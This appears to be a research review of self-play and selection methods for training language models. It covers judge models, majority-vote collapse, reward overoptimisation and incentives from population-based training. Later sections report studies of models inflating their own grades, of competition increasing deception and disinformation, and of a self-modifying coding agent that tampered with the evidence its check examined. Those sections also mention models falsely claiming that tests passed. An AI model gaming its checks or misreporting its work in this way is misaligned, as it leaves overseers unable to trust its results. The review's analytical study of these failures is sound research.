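J-Zero uses a third model, a judge, to score the answers. The solver's reward is the judge's score, while the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly and a penalty for repetition. As the solver improved, a fixed judge might eventually be unable to tell better answers from worse ones. Chu and colleagues therefore retrain the judge in every round on pairs of answers, inferring which answer is better from how each was produced. In some pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from smaller subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt.

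Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the loop, compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of cases at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answers in only 21.1% of cases in the first round and in less than half until the fourth, though the rate later rose to 70–80%. By Claude's judgments, most of the labels on the second kind of pair were wrong for the first three rounds.

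J-Zero still improved over all ten rounds. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a judge that was never retrained, it reached 52.7 and 16.4, which is about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones. The judge that Chu and colleagues started with was an existing reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data, so J-Zero depended on outside information even though it needed no new data.

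Judges can also be easy to fool. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, gave nine models 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. The models chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. With explicit marking criteria, they scored 64% to 84%. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results don't represent judges' ordinary accuracy. Self-play may still lead a solver to produce such misleading answers, because every answer that fools the judge earns a reward.

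In SPADE, the proposer writes a complete practice environment as a program, including its scoring rules, along with a hint. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the two scores. If the solver scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.2 without it, the reward is 0.5. Impossible and trivial environments yield no reward because the hint doesn't change the score.

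The largest SPADE model, with 30 billion parameters, beat the best fixed-environment method by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. Documents from a large collection and a memory of earlier environments were both important to this result. Liu and colleagues let the model write its own scoring code, which extends self-play to tasks that have no verifier. But the checking is then no longer fully independent of the model, and if the scoring code contains a mistake, it will reward the wrong behaviour even when it runs correctly.

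### When the gains stop

Early gains often fade quickly. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, both R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined. *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used majority votes to train models that answer questions about images. Over two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.9 to 51.2 and then to 51.9, while the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.2 to 43.9 and then slipped to 43.8.

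Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models trained repeatedly on their own answers to maths problems. One model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds and a larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or lowered the score.

The amount of training in a round can vary widely, however. One round of J-Zero includes only 15 solver updates, so its ten rounds total 150, fewer than the 200 steps in the Absolute Zero re-run. J-Zero kept improving for longer than R-Zero and G-Zero under the same conditions, but this does not show that it could improve indefinitely.

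Errors in the answers used for training are one reason for these plateaus. Suppose a solver makes nine attempts at a question and all its wrong attempts give the same answer. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If the proposer moves on to harder questions and the chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training mostly reinforces the mistake. Wang and colleagues try to limit this with a data gate that keeps only questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's attempts agree. (Without any such gate, a self-play loop can collapse altogether.)

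A fixed judge can also limit a solver's progress. In J-Zero, the version with a fixed judge matched the full method for three rounds, then levelled off. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's assessment of itself. They observe that reported gains follow the same order.

The proposer may also run out of different things to ask. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 requests each, without examples, and calculated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The most varied set had about 12. A proposer given a dataset of 175 human-written examples reached about 29, more than the roughly 20 in the examples. Without outside material, different models produced very different requests, which suggests that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, strongly shapes what a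 proposer asks.

### New skills or better use of old ones?

A model's score can rise without the model learning anything new. Suppose it solves a problem in 5% of its attempts before training and 60% after. Given 100 attempts, the original model would have had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, so training made it more reliable at something it could already do. To test for new skills, researchers can give the original model many attempts and see whether it still fails on problems that the trained model solves.

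In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models trained with verified rewards. Given enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. The training used existing problems, so the result doesn't settle the question for self-play, but several results above suggest the same conclusion.

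PopuLoRA's teachers never earned a reward for solving problems, yet they scored almost as well as the students in programming and mathematics, so practice at solving can't be the main source of their improvement. In G-Zero, less than a tenth of the training data was mathematics, and the first 100 pairs of answers produced over 40% of the final gain in mathematics. So little data can't have taught the model much new mathematics. Huang and colleagues think the model learned to reason in a more structured way.

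J-Zero's gains were also uneven. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by 20 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but by less than 3 on SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge in 285 disciplines. One would expect this if self-play helped a model use knowledge from its earlier training without adding many new facts.

However, self-play can clearly create new skill when the rules supply enough information, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. For language models, a code executor supplies information by running programs whose output the model may not have been able to predict. SPADE adds knowledge from documents, which makes it harder to say how much of the gain came from self-play.

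PopuLoRA's LiveCodeBench result is probably the best candidate for a new skill. The score almost doubled from the base model's 14.3, while the single pair, with the same reward and the same number of steps per adapter, stayed close to 17. Better formatting or more careful reasoning should have helped the pair too. But Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave each adapter only one attempt per problem, so the base model might have solved many of the same problems with more attempts. The evidence suggests that most of the gains measured in these small models come from using existing abilities better, and it leaves open whether longer training or larger models would produce more new skills.

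If self-play mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent, it could also make unwanted behaviour more frequent. Yu and colleagues warn that models trained to be safe may still be capable of unsafe responses that self-play could strengthen. They quote an unsafe passage of reasoning from Absolute Zero as an example of what can emerge when nothing checks the intermediate steps.

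## Experiments that remove the checks from a self-play loop

Absolute Zero ran every program its model wrote before using it as an exercise, while R-Zero relied on majority votes among the model's own answers. The two methods differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which checks a loop needs. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by switching the checks on and off within one system. Other researchers have let models train on their own votes or grades until training failed. All these experiments measure lost accuracy and exploited rewards, but none tests whether a model acquired harmful aims.

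### Two checks, switched separately

The system in *Survive or Collapse* closely resembles Absolute Zero, but its 4-billion-parameter model trains on only one kind of task, predicting what a short Python program will print.

One check is the data gate, which follows Absolute Zero's rule that an exercise enters the training pool only if the code executor can run its program twice and get the same output. This excludes, for example, many programs that list the letters of a word in no fixed order. A program that prints one of two results at random still passes half the time. With the gate off, every exercise in a readable format enters the pool.

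The other check is the reward. With a grounded reward, the solver receives 1 if its answer matches the executor's output and 0 otherwise. With an intrinsic reward, the solver answers each exercise 16 times, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 answers that match it.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate in eight further attempts. An attempt succeeds under the grounded reward if it matches the executor's output, and under the intrinsic reward if it matches the output that the proposer supplied when it wrote the exercise.

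### Full marks for a shared mistake

Suppose a program counts the different letters in "banana". The correct answer is 3, but a solver that counts repeated letters will get 6. If all sixteen attempts give 6, each earns an intrinsic reward of 16/16 = 1, although none is correct. The average intrinsic reward is then 1 and the accuracy is 0, which is the largest possible gap.

A solver can reach this point gradually. Suppose the right answer is 3, and out of sixteen attempts, ten give 6, five give 3 and one gives 2. Each attempt earns 0.625, 0.3125 or 0.0625 respectively, and the average is 0.49. The training algorithm makes an answer more likely if it earned more than its group's average and less likely if it earned less, so it strengthens the wrong answer, 6, and weakens the right one. If the next sixteen attempts contain thirteen 6s and three 3s, the average reward rises to 0.70 while accuracy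 falls from 0.31 to 0.19. Once all sixteen attempts agree, they all earn the same reward, so the reward no longer changes the solver.

Rewarding agreement can also favour correct answers, even when most answers are wrong. If three of sixteen attempts give the correct answer, 3, and the other thirteen each give a different wrong number, each correct answer earns a reward of 0.19 and each wrong one 0.06. The method works unless attempts share the same mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

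### Results with and without the gate

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations on Python and on a small artificial language. They left out the gated run with an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | before training | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
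| grounded | grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| grounded | intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| intrinsic | intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| grounded | grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| intrinsic | grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| grounded | intrinsic | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| intrinsic | intrinsic | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every gated run learned, while every ungated run lost almost all the accuracy it started with. Pu and colleagues found the same split when they tested the models on writing code and on finding the input that produces a given output.

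The ungated solvers with intrinsic rewards came to agree on wrong answers, and the gap between reward and accuracy reached nearly 1 within about 200 training steps. The ungated solvers with grounded rewards also failed, which Pu and colleagues attribute to a pool that filled with programs whose output varied from run to run. A solver could reason correctly about such a program and still receive no reward. This explains why learning stopped, but less clearly why the solvers also lost the skill they started with.

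The artificial language helps separate the two failures. It has 15 operators, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, so no exercise is ambiguous. Without the gate, solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy, and only those with intrinsic rewards collapsed. False agreement therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of Python. The test had 150 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The fall to 0.18 is too large to be luck, though luck could partly explain the gated runs' improvement to between 0.60 and 0.63.

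Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate was enough for stability under every reward they tested. But even in the gated run with intrinsic rewards for both roles, the executor, which is outside the model, still checked every program.

### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

Two of the ungated Python runs used an intrinsic solver but had different proposers. The run whose proposer had a grounded reward reached false agreement in fewer steps than the run whose proposer relied on its own claimed answers. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

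They attribute this to the kind of exercise each proposer writes. Access to the executor's output encourages clean, precise programs, and sixteen answers to a precise question can converge quickly, while answers to a muddled one tend to scatter. The solver never receives the proposer's information about the truth and is still rewarded only for agreement.

The published reward formulas suggest another reason. If all the solver's answers are 6 when the correct answer is 3, its success rate by the executor's standard is zero, so the grounded proposer receives a reward of 1. The solver also receives 1, so both roles are rewarded for the solver's mistake. An intrinsic proposer that made the same mistake would have claimed 6 as the answer and received 0, which pushes it towards other exercises.

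The evidence for the paradox is much weaker than the evidence for the gate because it comes from comparing one run with another. Clean exercises also can't be harmful on their own, because the same pair of rewards reached an accuracy of 0.67 with the gate on.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested gates that let some failed exercises through. At a leak rate of 5%, each exercise that fails the executor's check has a 5% chance of entering the pool. The share of bad exercises in the pool also depends on how many fail. If 600 of 1,000 exercises fail, a 5% leak admits 30 bad exercises alongside 400 good ones, so about 7% of the new material is bad. A 40% leak admits 240 bad exercises, or about 38%.

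With intrinsic rewards for both roles and no leakage, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training exercises was 0.16, though Pu and colleagues elsewhere describe it as near zero. At 5% leakage the gap rose to 0.44, while accuracy on separate validation exercises fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, but only 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of tasks did not reveal even this collapse, since at 40% leakage it was 0.329, slightly above its value before training.

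The gap therefore gave a much earlier warning than the validation scores. But measuring it requires correct answers to at least a sample of the training problems, and people often use intrinsic rewards because they don't have them.

In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy kept up with the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. This is a far larger loss than in the run that leaked 5% from the beginning. A late leak may be more harmful than an early one, but with only one run of each, the difference may also be chance.

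Learning stalled after about 440 steps even when the gate had no leak. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises entered the pool, so the solver had little new to practise on. Loosening the gate didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside.

### Clean problems are not always enough

*Survive or Collapse* treats data quality as the deciding factor, but agreement rewards have also failed on problems that people wrote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on existing problems and treated the most common of its 32 answers to each as correct. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On a collection of about 17,000 problems, mostly from competition mathematics, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed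 as its reward for agreement rose sharply. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

A model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) failed in a similar way on science questions. It could still do much of the reasoning, but training had taught it to ignore the result. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts also gave 0.

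Majority voting also led to a sharp decline in three models tested in *Co-rewarding* (2025), while a variant that used rephrased questions remained stable. Comparing answers across different wordings presumably makes it harder for a model to settle on one meaningless reply.

It isn't clear why the gated agreement runs in *Survive or Collapse* avoided this collapse. Pu and colleagues penalized drift from the original model ten times as strongly as Shafayat and colleagues did, and used half as many problems per step. Their reward also rose with each additional matching answer, whereas Shafayat and colleagues rewarded only the most common answer. Any of these differences might have prevented the collapse, or only delayed it beyond the end of the runs, which lasted at most 700 steps. The results therefore support the claim that a gate is enough under the conditions Pu and colleagues tested, but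 not for agreement rewards in general. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which investigates when majority votes can replace verification, describes the question as unsettled.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks. On the competition problems, stopping then would have preserved about 75% of the final performance reached by training on true answers.

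### Valid exercises that teach very little

An exact verifier doesn't ensure that a proposer writes useful exercises. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler checks every step of a proof. For each theorem still unproved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler theorem, which a solver tried to prove eight times.

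The proposer's reward was zero if every attempt failed or if the exercise was among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise, the reward was the failure rate multiplied by a score for relevance and clarity from the Guide, a third copy of the model. For example, if two of eight attempts succeeded and the Guide's score was 0.4, the reward would be 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score, the proposer increasingly wrote long statements that joined several claims with "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its exercises, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion in its exercises became nearly ten times as long as in the targets. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, so a proposer can probably make an exercise harder by hiding one provable claim among several others, without adding any useful mathematics.

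Without the Guide, the solver had far more exercises it could learn from, but it proved fewer of the target theorems. Bailey and colleagues project that it would eventually prove 65.5% of them, compared with 67.1% with the Guide. This 1.6-point loss is modest, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. The degenerate exercises wasted practice, but the version without the Guide still clearly beat training on the target theorems alone.

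When the proposer was left untrained, it could not learn to exploit its reward, but the solver soon mastered the problems it proposed, and the final result was worse than without the Guide. Training the proposer without showing it the unproved theorems gave an even worse result, no better than training on the targets alone.

A gate that tests only whether an exercise is valid would have admitted all the "or" statements. Judging usefulness required an additional standard, which came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues read exercises from a long trial run, identified their flaws and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to exercises with those flaws.

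*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces this judgment with a calculation. Its proposer gets a higher reward if an exercise would change the solver's weights in the same direction as a verified proof of a related theorem. The experiment ran each method only once on the same 3,323 theorems, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave models even more control over their rewards. Each model answered a question and then graded its answer from 0 to 1, and the grade was its reward. If an answer deserves 0.2, a model can gain an extra 0.8 by grading it 1, without improving the answer.

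The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for 500 rounds. When the larger model summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, but the quality of its summaries, measured by their overlap with reference texts, stayed around 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure instead, the quality score reached about 0.20.

In another version, the models still graded themselves but the grades didn't affect their reward. Their grades for summaries still exceeded the measured quality by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward, so more than half the inflation was overconfidence that was present without the reward. There was less room for inflation, about 0.20, when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. The smaller model got 75% of its single-digit sums right while inflating its grades, so a model can exploit its reward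 without abandoning the task.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, which means interfering with how reward is measured instead of earning it through the task. A reward for writing high numbers is enough to explain the result, so the term need not imply a plan to deceive. They warn that more capable models might inflate grades to influence decisions about their own deployment, even when the grades no longer affect reward, but their experiment doesn't test this.

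Self-judgment can still be useful for a few rounds. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that its model became a better judge as well as a better writer, but that the gains would likely level off. Scores can also inflate without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly revised essays using feedback from a model evaluator, whose scores rose while human readers' scores fell.

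### When the judge is a separate model

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model then trains to score highly with that reward model. It can't set its own score, but it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, which then trained a language model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

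R(d) = d (α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting point. α reflects the initial benefit of training, and β reflects how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score rises to about 1.8 at d = 4.5, then falls back to its starting value of zero at d = 12.2, while the smaller reward model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem.

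A natural remedy is to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model in every round. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. In the example, four rounds would turn a gain of zero at d = 12.2 into a gain of about 6.8. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated gold judge. Refreshing the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score eventually fell below zero as the language model moved far from its starting point, but in later rounds it stayed positive even at large distances. The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the language model from its original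 weights each round. Most gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

Results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's language model. After overoptimisation in the second round, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, despite the new reward models. This arrangement is closest to Gao and colleagues' assumption that distances add up, but it produced none of the predicted benefit. Mixing the old and new weights worked better on average, but the most badly damaged runs still didn't recover.

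*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also studies the single-round case, but with a larger gold judge of 70 billion parameters. It proposes a new formula that fits its results closely. None of the three studies measures the errors people make when they judge answers, because the gold judge in each is a model.

Self-play normally continues training from the latest version of the model, the arrangement that did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A self-play system could instead keep its verified exercises and retrain the original model on them in each generation. This would discard bad habits stored only in the weights, but not those the exercises teach.

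## Experiments on what selection rewards besides the intended skill

A learner can raise its score by exploiting a faulty judge. Even when the judge is accurate, it can raise its score by changing the problems it will face next. Suppose a news website scores its recommender on how well it predicts which article a reader will click. The recommender can become more accurate by learning to predict better, or by showing articles that make readers more predictable and drive unpredictable readers away.

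*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when learners take the second route. It calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Its experiments tested whether population-based training (PBT) can reveal an incentive that ordinary training keeps hidden.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

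In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the other player is the learner itself one step earlier. The learner's reward depends on its previous action, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
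| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did before, defecting earns it half a point more on the current step and a full point less on the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, so one that always defects averages −0.5.

The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so that each training update counted only the immediate reward. The designers wanted a short-sighted learner because it has nothing to gain from changing its future inputs. A learner that works as designed should defect, so cooperation is a failure in this test because it shows that the learner has begun to act to improve its future situation.

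PBT used the same reward as its fitness score, measured on the last step before each round of copying. Suppose learner A cooperates 90% of the time and learner B 10%. If each action is independent of the one before, a learner that cooperates with probability p has an expected reward of

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

That gives −0.05 for A and −0.45 for B, so PBT tends to copy A over B. Defecting always wins when a training update compares two actions after the same history, but PBT compares learners with different histories, and cooperators have better ones. In Price equation terms, cooperation covaries positively with the number of copies.

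Without PBT, learners almost never failed the test. With PBT they often did when the population was large and the intervals between rounds of copying were short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give copying more chances to outweigh the updates that push towards defection. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The PBT experiments described earlier used at most 80 learners, so the results for the largest populations may overstate the problem in practice. Still, the designers' safeguard in the training algorithm worked on its own, and adding a selection step based on the same score undid it.

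One explanation is that PBT evaluates learners over a longer period than a single update does. Cooperation also appeared when PBT was replaced with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps, but not when the loop covered only one step. However, PBT produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every step, so there must be another cause.

Krueger and colleagues point to the link between a learner's present behaviour and its past. Suppose five learners all cooperate, each earning 0, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. One step later, both have previously defected, so both earn −0.5, less than the three cooperators. From then on, the reward table implies that PBT will replace the defectors with cooperators.

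This second mechanism doesn't need a population. With a single learner, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a favourable starting position. Without one, it always learned to defect.

The effect also appeared in a task of predicting two numbers that vary randomly around 0, so the best guess for each is normally 0. If the guess for one number exceeds 0.5, however, the other number becomes exactly 0 on the next step. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Guessing 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary training produced the intended solution, while PBT with large populations often produced models that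 gave up accuracy on one number to make the other predictable.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner enters that copy next.

If the previous occupant cooperates with probability q, the newcomer's expected reward is q − p/2 − 1/2, so its own cooperation can only lower its score. If A and B from the earlier example trade places at every step, A's expected reward is −0.85 because it follows B, and B's is 0.35 because it follows A. This reverses their earlier ranking, so PBT copies B, the defector.

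Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tasks to nearly the level seen without PBT. It worked less well when populations were small and the intervals between copying were very short. With 10 learners and copying after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news website with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article a reader would choose. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders with PBT and 20 without it. PBT copied weights between recommenders every ten steps based on accuracy and changed no other settings.

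PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of readers and their interests shift faster, and interests shifted further overall. Because faster learning could explain some of this, Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, since more predictable readers also raise accuracy.

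Readers also changed without PBT, because the researchers built the simulation that way, and one type of reader usually came to dominate the site. The experiment therefore shows that selection can speed up and enlarge an existing effect. The result also depended on the simulation's settings, including one that made the mix of readers change faster than the readers' interests.

Rotation did not noticeably reduce the shifts under PBT, and without PBT it made learning worse. Each copy of the website gradually acquired different readers, so a recommender that moved to another copy faced a different task. Real users would probably present the same difficulty, because they can't serve as interchangeable copies of one environment.

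### Winning over an audience

These learners were tiny, and their environments contained a planted incentive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for unwanted side effects in language models that compete for people's approval. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches, political campaign statements, and social media posts about news articles.

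For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce the message the majority chose. Another, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

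Models trained with text feedback won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons against the untrained model. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
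| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, which can sound alarming when the starting rate is low. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024, which is still a large change. But the 14% rise in Llama's sales misrepresentation amounts to only about three more messages per thousand, which is less than the differences between repeated checks of the same untrained model.

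The audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't compare them with the original description or article. An invented detail that made a message more appealing would help it win, and the scoring had no penalty for invention. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it gave a death toll of 80 when the source reported at least 78. El and Zou count both as violations, but a model could make either error without intending to deceive.

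Winning more often and lying more did not always go together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won more often. El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so their results don't show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

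El and Zou tested whether simulated customers behave like real ones in one case, Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated audience preferred it 55.9% of the time. The simulation predicted people's choices well in this case, but the test didn't measure whether people would still choose a pitch after learning that it was inaccurate. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

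They also repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, income and similar facts. The models improved at winning by as much as before or more. Sales misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. So which harms increase depends partly on who is judging. Each model went through only one round of training, so the experiment can't show whether the harms would grow over generations.

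Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Evolving Deception* that deception becomes a stable strategy when agents improve through competition. Their agents bid for contracts, reflected on how the bidding went and rewrote their own instructions, without any change to their weights. One model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% when it had permission to deceive, and its deception increased. But even before rewriting their instructions, and without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions. The results therefore show agents refining a habit they already had. Because each agent rewrote its instructions only once, the results don't show that deception remains stable over many generations.

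### Agents that rewrite their own code

Copying only the winners can eliminate a learner that would have become useful later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, avoid this by keeping nearly every version of the agent they evolve. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run commands. The agent improves by editing its own program, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

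In each round, the system selects a parent from an archive of agents. It can select any agent, but it favours those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the system discovered better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, improved less. Performance dropped twice along the line of descent to the best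 SWE-bench agent, and a strict promotion test would have rejected those weaker agents.

Part of the measured gain came from selecting on a small set of tasks. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but by 16.5 points on the full test. Most of the improvement was still real. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and it improved the performance of other language models that were not used in the search.

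Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their main runs. In a further experiment, they gave the system the different goal of stopping a language model from making up the results of tools it hadn't used. The model sometimes falsely wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed. The researchers scored agents on whether an automatic check found made-up results, with a maximum score of 2.

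One agent scored 1.67 through changes that somewhat reduced the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem, by interfering with the evidence that the check relied on. It had been instructed to leave that evidence alone. Any promotion test using the same score would have ranked the agent that cheated higher.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it did not stop all cheating, because the agents could still alter the records that the check examined. A safer design would keep those records outside the code that agents may change. The experiment provides one clear case but no estimate of how often such cases occur.

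*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues, without measurements, that selection will also favour agents that behave well during evaluation but unsafely in use, and that this gap will widen with each generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent supports the paper's premise that a proxy score can rank a false solution above a real one, but that agent didn't behave differently when unobserved.

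Later systems have changed how selection works and what agents may edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole family lines. In the original system, agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Others, including Hyperagents, also make the procedure for self-modification editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Preventing a system from altering its evaluation becomes more important as it can rewrite more of this machinery.

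### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an experiment on whether a model that learns reward hacking also starts to misbehave in other ways. The experiment is relevant to what might happen after a training loop rewards a hack. It used neither self-play nor a population, so it doesn't show whether competition makes hacks more likely or spreads their effects.

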